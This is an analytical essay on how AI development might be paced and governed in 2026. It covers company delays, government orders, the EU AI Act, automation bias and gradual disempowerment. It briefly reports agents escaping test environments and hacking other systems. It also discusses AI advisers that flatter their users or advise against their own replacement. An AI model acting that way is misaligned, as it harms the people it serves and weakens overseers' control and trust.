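On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary.

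Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Both views can be right. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over the next company in a six-week delay, while the world gets equally powerful AI almost on schedule because other companies keep working. Competition is only part of the explanation. As Lifland notes, Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so it can still look for better ways to train the model when it starts.

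Suppose Anthropic led the field by three months and stopped completely. If the next company carried on as before, it would catch up in three months. A leader that stops alone can therefore delay progress by roughly the length of its lead, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The waiting period applies to each new model, so it delays progress more than a single late start would.

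| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

The first two delays are Lifland's medians. He gives one range for waits of 60 to 90 days, up to 5 months for white-collar work. The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that the delay is short because researchers can carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland does not independently confirm his estimates.

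### Whether rivals could slow down together

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going ahead whatever the others do, even though all of them might prefer that everyone slowed down. The events of 2026 fit this only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted short delays, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading after it announced its delay, Parekh reported in a December newsletter. Investors seem not to mind a delay of six weeks, but this doesn't show how they would react to a delay of two years.

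Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Siddiqui reports that Altman had also discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff, but that rivals might find it hard to agree on one.

Companies can easily agree in principle to slow down, but nobody can yet check whether a rival has actually done it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that companies should use the extra time for preventive controls, which still seem to be missing. In its description of one proposal for a joint pause, Fudan University explains that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without achieving its safety goals, so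 the proposal would apply only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may also break competition law, so they might need a government's permission.

Some people doubt that the companies mean it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead". Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". A company could best show that it is sincere by accepting limits it couldn't lift by itself, and only a government can impose such limits.

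### The US government's order in June

The US government has shown that it can cut off access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff, so the company had to switch both models off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

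The government used export controls, so it didn't need a new law. Its letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software weaknesses, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but officials had not given outsiders enough information to judge its account.

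The government then relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let some American companies use Mythos, the same day OpenAI gave a new model a limited release (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government lifted the restrictions four days later, after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*.

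So a government can withdraw a leading model worldwide within hours. A hospital in Madrid that relied on Fable had no say in the decision and no way to appeal it. However, the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, and it would not have worked on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block dangerous training and releases, but only through a clear procedure that rules out "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still thinks the power has fewer problems than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The June order supports both points, since it was fast and effective, but almost nobody outside the government could tell whether it was justified.

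### Binding rules and declarations

One way to tell a rule from a declaration is to ask what happens to someone who ignores it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their access to the EU market and fining their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

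The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over the release of models but little power over training, when companies make many of the choices that are hardest to undo.

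The Act also contains one of the few binding rules that directly concern human reasoning. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this is likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover a chatbot that deliberately frightened the man into an unnecessary operation, but not one that gave him good advice for twenty years until he could no longer judge advice for himself.

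The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree, but the June order shows that presidents can act faster than legislatures.

The US Congress has several bills before it but has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI, so American states have led. Amodei wants a federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and the waiting period. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also supports three chip bills meant to help restrain China. Amodei says the federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas and should not weaken companies' liability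 for the harm they cause.

Anthropic proposed less in its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only after convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Public criticism may have improved the company's position, but AI companies are still helping to write the rules they will have to follow.

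China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news portal ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). This is only a plan, but the security assessments in China's 2023 rules already give its government a binding check before release, whereas the United States has mostly improvised.

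Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither president has to answer to anyone if he ignores it.

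Six countries and ten companies, including France, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

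Declarations can still help, because they give officials a reason to keep meeting and a later treaty may reuse their wording. But a company that breaks a declaration risks only embarrassment.

Opinions differ on where binding limits should start. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with American regulation, although the group's larger plan is international. Lifland argues that domestic limits can't be enough, because he thinks development must be slowed for years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would have the United States pause AI research to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. Amodei replies to such proposals that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. A national law might secure most of the time needed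 if it takes two years, but Trump and Xi or their successors will have to agree on limits if it takes ten.

### Organisations that adopt AI

A hospital or a bank doesn't decide how powerful AI becomes, but it does decide what its staff stop doing for themselves.

American firms are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. In a November report, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the adopters. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

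Each of these decisions was sensible for the firm that made it, and perhaps only their combined effect is decisive. The firms' own copies are safe from an order like the one in June, but they can still carry a slant from training. That slant matters little for food delivery and much more for a service that summarises the news.

Governments are important buyers too. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. If a developer changes its main model to win that business, its other customers get the change as well.

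A supplier can also refuse a government's terms. Early in 2026, Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute. This weakens the premise that governments will always get the strongest systems first, at least while they have to buy them from private companies.

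The choice of how to adopt AI probably affects reasoning skill the most, and is the easiest for a public body to influence without slowing AI. A medical regulator could require trainees to diagnose a certain number of cases unaided before they use AI, and would not need to negotiate with China to do so.

### Staff, investors, courts and voters

More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics asked why people who could stop the work themselves wanted the government to do it, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma is a partial answer, since engineers who stop work at one company can't make other companies stop.

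OpenAI's employees have already reversed a decision by the board that was supposed to supervise the company. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he was back within a week. Employees could use the same power to refuse to work on a dangerous model.

Employees' power to influence AI companies by threatening to leave may not last. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, and the threat weakens once a company can operate without the people making it. Staff may therefore lose their influence irreversibly, in a form of gradual disempowerment, and this could happen before the models they worry about are built.

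A listed company has to care what its investors think because they can replace its directors and sell its shares. The rise in Anthropic's shares after its delay is mildly encouraging, but share prices move for many reasons. Shareholders also profit from dependence on AI as long as customers keep paying, so they seem to have little reason to ask for a chatbot that people need less.

Courts can order companies to pay or to stop, but usually only after someone has been harmed and brings a claim. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. The rule is useful because organisations that adopt AI can't blame the software for what it tells people.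 But Moffatt could show that the chatbot had given him false information and that he had lost money as a result. A generation of doctors who never learned to diagnose without AI would have no obvious claim, and neither would their patients until something went wrong.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that lawsuits alone aren't enough because they don't give companies the right incentives. For example, a company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe it caused, and so have too little reason to prevent it.

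Voters can change who writes the laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, Parekh noted in another December newsletter, and calls for new restrictions on AI are growing. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. Voters also can't choose a party's AI policies separately from the rest of its platform. By the next congressional election, in November 2028, companies may have released several more generations of models.

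How well voters can act as a check also depends on how they reason. Before the 2026 midterms, 21 percent of American adults said they had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot measure, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The title suggests that using AI has not yet made people uncritical of it. But if voters got most of their political information from chatbots, the companies they are supposed to restrain would be supplying their evidence.

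### Who is responsible and who is exposed

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can reconsider between them. The panel held developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors", such as governments, regulators and standards bodies, most responsible for dealing with the risks. It judged users and the general public most vulnerable.

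Several of the listed risks concern reasoning directly, such as overreliance on AI, loss of human autonomy and loss of a shared picture of reality. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance. They also ranked centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and one expert noted that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

The people most exposed to a risk are often not the ones responsible for controlling it. Airline passengers suffer most in a crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. MIT's researchers point out that other dangerous industries protect people through compulsory standards, enforcement and liability, while comparable rules for AI are new or absent. Without such rules, a company that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, and the people who would benefit have little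 power to make its rivals slow down too.

The study defines responsibility as a combination of who ought to act, who has the skills and resources to act, and who causes the harm. A government could score highly because people think it should protect them, even if it has no law that would let it do so. The result is therefore better evidence of whom experts would blame than of who can decide. The panel also consisted of people who study or manage AI risks, and a panel of teachers might have assigned more responsibility to schools.

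The comparison with airlines also fails for deskilling, because a user can lose a skill by relying on a chatbot that works perfectly, whereas a passenger's trust can't make an engine fail. One expert argued that people affected by AI lack the leverage to reduce its risks, and that holding them responsible would misplace accountability. That is fair for someone who has to deal with an insurer's AI, but less convincing for a hospital manager or a university. The study would count them among the organisations that deploy or use AI, and they can still decide which tasks people must be able to do without AI.

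| Choice | Likely deciders | Typical speed | Checks on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train or delay a stronger model | Heads of a few frontier companies | Seconds to halt a job, weeks or months to delay a model | Boards and staff; a government with power to block training; rivals, who can cancel out much of a delay |
| Release a model and set its defaults | The same companies | Days | US export controls; the European Commission within the EU; China's security assessments; nobody, once people have downloaded the weights |
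| Adopt AI in government and the armed forces | Presidents, ministers and defence officials | Weeks to buy, possibly years to replace | Legislatures and courts; suppliers that refuse the terms |
| Adopt AI in firms, hospitals and schools | Managers, professional bodies and local authorities | Weeks to begin, possibly years to reverse | Regulators, customers and liability in court |
| Pass binding laws | Congress and the president; the EU's institutions; China's leadership | Usually years | In democracies, courts and voters; the president's veto in the United States |
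| Agree limits between states | Above all the US and Chinese leaders | A day for a declaration, usually years for a treaty | Legislatures that must ratify a treaty; inspections, if the states allow them |

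## When decision-makers themselves rely on AI

Decision-makers may well consult an AI before they act, whether they are a president blocking a model, a chief executive delaying one, or a hospital manager deciding what trainees must learn to do without AI. Their reasoning matters more than most people's because others have to live with their decisions.

### Four degrees of reliance

Suppose a health minister has to decide how many knee replacements to pay for next year. She could use AI in four ways.

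- **AI informs.** She reads its summary of the evidence and works out a number herself.
- **AI recommends.** It proposes a number, and nothing happens until she approves it.
- **AI decides unless someone objects.** Its number takes effect on Friday if she does nothing.
- **AI decides.** It sets the number and pays the hospitals, and she finds out afterwards, if at all.

If a decision-maker is too busy to review an AI's output, a recommendation waits for her approval, but a decision that needs no approval takes effect, including any mistakes. If she approves every recommendation she receives, those recommendations effectively become decisions too, even though the rules still require her approval.

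Most known uses of AI at the top of government only inform or recommend. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. In September 2026, the United Arab Emirates launched an AI adviser for its whole Cabinet (Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026)). It is meant to support decisions and speed up the study of projects, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*. That month, AI tools also shaped the discussion at a meeting of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which approved a nurseries project among other things (The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026)).

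The Emirates' wider plan probably goes further. The government wants AI agents to handle half of its operations, services and tasks within two years, according to webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the platform in November. Officials could hardly approve so much work case by case at that speed, so many tasks would presumably go ahead unless someone objected.

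AI apparently has less power in Albania, despite its grander title. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders. According to Kalemi's (2026) *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella presented a procurement reform to the public in November 2026. But the economy minister has described using AI in procurement itself as an aim for autumn of the following year (MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

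Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court rejected the request in October 2026, partly because the lawmakers lacked standing. It also stressed that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). A person should therefore still be accountable for whatever Diella recommends.

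Armed forces disclose much less. General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, said in October 2025 that he was using a chatbot to improve how he made decisions. The most troubling report came from +972 Magazine, which said in April 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about twenty seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The army disputed this and said its analysts had to check every target independently. If the report is right, Lavender's recommendations stood as decisions unless someone objected.

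Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system a vote on its board in October 2025, though the human directors can outvote it. Most decisions that AI makes alone are small and frequent. For example, banks let software refuse suspicious card payments, which works fairly well because customers soon complain when a payment is wrongly refused.

### Professionals who follow wrong advice

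Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the system failed to flag.

Wrong AI advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms, with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion on 12 of the 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the AI was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Part of each drop comes from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

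Other professionals have been better at resisting wrong AI advice. In an experiment on judging tumour samples, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts gave up a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7 percent). They corrected a mistake of their own in only 29, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice was higher than 7 percent. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors worse, which is a bad sign for governments that adopt AI to work faster.

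There is less evidence about officials and managers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 that 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. They ran the experiment soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly flagged parents for benefit fraud, which may have made the civil servants wary. In a 2025 experiment described in Harvard Business Review, more than 300 executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than those who talked to colleagues. However, the experiment covered only one share in one month, and optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate in another month.

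Having an AI show its reasons does not always protect decision-makers from bad advice. When Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with doctors, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can even make people rely on AI more. They help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone.

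Sources can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatologists answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI in the citations, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought they saw some. The difference is too large to dismiss, even with such small numbers.

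*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. This is evidently not enough, because over-reliance persisted in Chanda and colleagues' study, where all the doctors wrote down their own answer first.

Making it easier to disagree with an AI may help too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A minister who can approve an AI's budget proposals with one click but must write a memo to reject them will probably approve too many.

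### When a human check adds accuracy

A Microsoft study of medical diagnosis gives a strong reason to defer to AI. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026), the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while the doctors correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

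*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported an earlier version of the study, in which the system solved up to 85 percent of the journal's cases and 21 doctors solved 19.9 percent. That result was easier to dismiss because the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, a restriction The Stack noted in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In 2026 the doctors had reference materials, and the gap was still very large. A hospital would send many of these patients to a specialist, so comparing the system with generalists somewhat overstates its advantage.

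These studies compared AI alone with doctors alone. Trials have not shown that a doctor who checks the AI does better than both. *AI Consilium* describes three randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the other two, AI improved the doctors' results, but doctors with AI did not reliably beat AI alone.

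A little arithmetic explains how this can happen. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. A human check adds accuracy only if:

c(1 − a) > s·a

In Chanda and colleagues' data, the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 mistakes but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the cases where it had been right. They would have done about five points better by copying it every time. At those rates, their checking would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 76 percent of the time. As AI improves, checking gets harder to justify on accuracy alone. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, even a person who catches every mistake lowers overall accuracy if they also change more than about 1 percent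 of its right answers to wrong ones.

In the same data, either the doctor or the AI had the right answer at first in 94 percent of cases, so a better way to check which one to believe could help a lot. People are most likely to know which to believe when they have information the AI lacks. A doctor may have seen that the man with the bad knee can barely get out of his chair, and a minister may know that her coalition partner will bring down the government over a closed hospital.

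Accuracy also weights every mistake equally, though some are much worse than others. A check that changes a few right answers to wrong ones may still be worth having if it prevents an unnecessary amputation or an accidental war.

However, nobody knows the value of *a* for a cabinet's decisions. Microsoft could score its system because each case had a known diagnosis, but there is no known correct answer to whether to sign a treaty. A government therefore can't tell from AI's good record in medicine whether it should defer to AI about foreign policy.

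### Why institutions might stop serving people

Even if AI gives each decision-maker perfectly good advice, people could end up with less and less say. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems needed people. People steer institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also depend on their work, taxes and cooperation. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil money, which need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

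Norway is an awkward example for the argument because it has both great oil wealth and a healthy democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its people's work and taxes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that the argument treats society as a set of systems and leaves little room for people who organise and fight. Workers and voters did win many of their rights by fighting for them, but strikes succeeded because employers needed the strikers, so this history partly supports the argument.

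Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI removes the need for human participation. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states fear falling behind other states. In their scenario, politicians still pass laws, but they increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Elections continue, but neither voters nor elected officials can judge the government's work without asking an AI.

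Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes the implications of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and machines, could have AI invest for them, and could tax whatever AIs earned. Kulveit replied in the comments that property is safe only while the state protects it, so people would depend on the state more than they do now. Another commenter added that people who lose their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

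Davidson also doubts that presidents and heads of AI companies would lose power if their AIs did what they wanted, and expects power to become concentrated in a few hands. He estimates that all humans losing power despite AI being aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit answered that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution rather than controlling it. For instance, British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no real say in how the government spends them. An AI that works for a government might likewise follow the government's interests over those of any minister.

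David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, also uses kings as an example, asking how absolute rulers became figureheads (quoted by Wilbin). But as a reader pointed out under Davidson's post, kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British monarchs gave way partly because they knew about such executions. A loss of power to AI that followed this pattern would look more like a takeover than a gradual decline.

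The last part of the argument is that the losses reinforce one another. If AI takes people's jobs and the state shares out the proceeds, as most of us would expect, the state will control everyone's income while needing hardly anyone. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares such answers to a shell game. People rely on the state to rescue the economy, on culture to rescue the state, and on the economy or the state to rescue culture, although AI weakens human influence over all three.

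Jedlička objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people who see what is happening to mobilise against it, perhaps with serious conflict, and thinks this could halt or reverse the trend. Davidson asks why institutions that serve people now wouldn't keep one another doing so. He adds that a slow decline would leave time to respond, with much better AI to help. Kulveit answers that by then weaker AIs will already have changed what companies and governments want, and those institutions will own the better AI.

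Events in 2026 slightly favour Jedlička, since AI companies' staff and the public both called for limits. But employers and governments still needed people then, so the real test would come later. The argument better supports the conclusion that most people could lose influence to a few than that everyone could lose it. If only a few people keep their influence, a great deal depends on how well they reason.

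### Whose reasoning matters

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that groups depend on their members in different ways. One accurate shot is enough to bring down an incoming missile, but a sea wall around an island protects everyone only as well as its lowest section allows.

If one excellent team discovers that a training method is dangerous, everyone can benefit, so it makes sense to give the best researchers the best AI. A voluntary pause, however, depends on every company taking part. If five companies stop but a sixth has persuaded itself that its model is safe, development continues at the sixth company's pace. Better reasoning therefore helps far more at the least careful company than at the most careful one, where it achieves very little.

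Leaders seldom settle technical questions alone. A president can't judge an alignment test, so he or she relies on experts to say what it means and which responses are feasible. If the experts themselves lost skill, it would be especially hard to notice, because hardly anyone can check them.

The public makes fewer of the decisions, but it limits what elected leaders dare to do. Voters only need to recognise a bad treaty, which is usually easier than designing a good one. A voter who couldn't write a better bill can still ask whether this one would put one company in charge of testing its rivals. Bad bills are harder to recognise if the people who wrote them used AI to disguise their effects.

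Improving only the best reasoners is also risky. A government with much better strategic advice than its courts, opposition and citizens could use that advice to make itself impossible to remove, and outsiders might never learn that it had this advice. Better reasoning among the whole population is much harder to misuse in this way.

Which group to help first depends on the decision at stake. For the pace of AI development over the next two or three years, the reasoning of perhaps a few hundred leaders and experts probably matters most, because there is too little time to improve everyone else's. Whether people keep their skills depends on thousands of decisions in schools, hospitals and firms, so the general level of reasoning matters more in that case.

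### AI advisers as a brake

Some people who work on AI safety hope that AI could improve the reasoning of those few hundred decision-makers. If presidents and chief executives all had competent, honest AI advisers, the advisers might warn them that a race to superintelligence was too dangerous, and the leaders might agree to stop.

A simple game shows how a warning could persuade companies not to race. Two companies can each pause or race. Each gets 4 if both pause, 2 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while the other races. If a company that races alone gets 5, racing is better whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But if their advisers convince both companies that racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner might well lose control of its own AI, each expects to do better by pausing if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

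Both companies have to believe the warning, however. If only one does, the other still expects a payoff of 5 and races, and the convinced company gains nothing by stopping alone. Rivals whose advisers disagree about the risk could easily end up in this position.

The AI advisers would also have to be good at a kind of reasoning that is hard to train, because there are no past races to superintelligence to learn from. An adviser that excels at mathematics and diagnosis could still be a poor judge of whether China would keep an agreement.

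Another problem is that AI advisers may not be honest. The companies that train them would be the ones that had to stop developing AI, so they have a motive to train away any tendency to criticise AI development. A chatbot that flatters its users may tell a confident chief executive that his company is the responsible one. Even an unwelcome warning might be suspect, because a new model usually replaces the one giving the advice, and people are rightly cautious when an employee recommends against hiring a successor.

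Leaders would also have to listen to their AI advisers. Davidson assumes that they would want truthful AI and could get it. A commenter on his post asks why, in that case, political leaders so regularly appoint bad advisers or listen to them. Decision-makers also reject good advice when it is inconvenient. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at its booster manufacturer warned that the weather was too cold. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Davidson partly accepts the commenter's objection. He thinks AI advisers are more likely to warn leaders clearly that everyone might die than that the future will be much worse than it could have been.

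Leaders already hear such warnings from people, including Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a lack of warnings can't be the main obstacle. An AI adviser would help most if rivals trusted it more than they trusted one another's experts, and to build that trust they would have to test it together. American and Chinese officials could start now by having it make ordinary forecasts, such as the size of next year's grain harvest, and comparing its record with their own long before they needed its advice on a race.

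## How human reasoning could end up

Human reasoning has improved in some periods and declined in others, but mostly slowly. *AI for Epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, a 2026 essay by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could make it far better or far worse than it has ever been. At best, finding out the truth would be easier than lying, and most people would have a fairly accurate picture of the world; at worst, nobody could work out what was going on.

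### Why good and bad reasoning might feed themselves

The argument has four premises:

- People who reason well can tell which tools and sources help them, so they choose better ones and come to reason better still.
- People who reason badly can't tell, so they keep poor tools and see no need for others.
- AI strengthens both of these loops.
- People and institutions correct their course at human speed, while AI changes what they have to deal with much faster.

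Forethought concludes that reasoning is "decently likely" to become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

The loops exist, but Forethought's historical examples may exaggerate their strength because they are all loops that lasted. Its good example is the Scientific Revolution. Its bad examples are cults that cut members off from doubting relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. But many cults fall apart within a few years, and many periods of open inquiry have ended. Forethought itself notes that people have little incentive to guard against errors while things are going well, which weakens the first premise.

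A reader commenting under the essay adds that people also have to want the truth. When people feel threatened, they look for allies and repeat what their allies say. They aren't checking facts, so a better fact-checking tool doesn't help them. A propagandist can exploit this without persuading anyone. If he produces enough convincing fakes, people will correctly conclude that they can't tell what is real, and many will stop trying.

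For the third premise, Forethought points out that developers train new models on text that older models wrote, so errors can carry over. Early AI systems also shape what users expect, and therefore what companies can sell. People who are used to flattery may not buy a blunter product. But users complained about the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, so customers can also press companies to correct a fault, at least when it is obvious.

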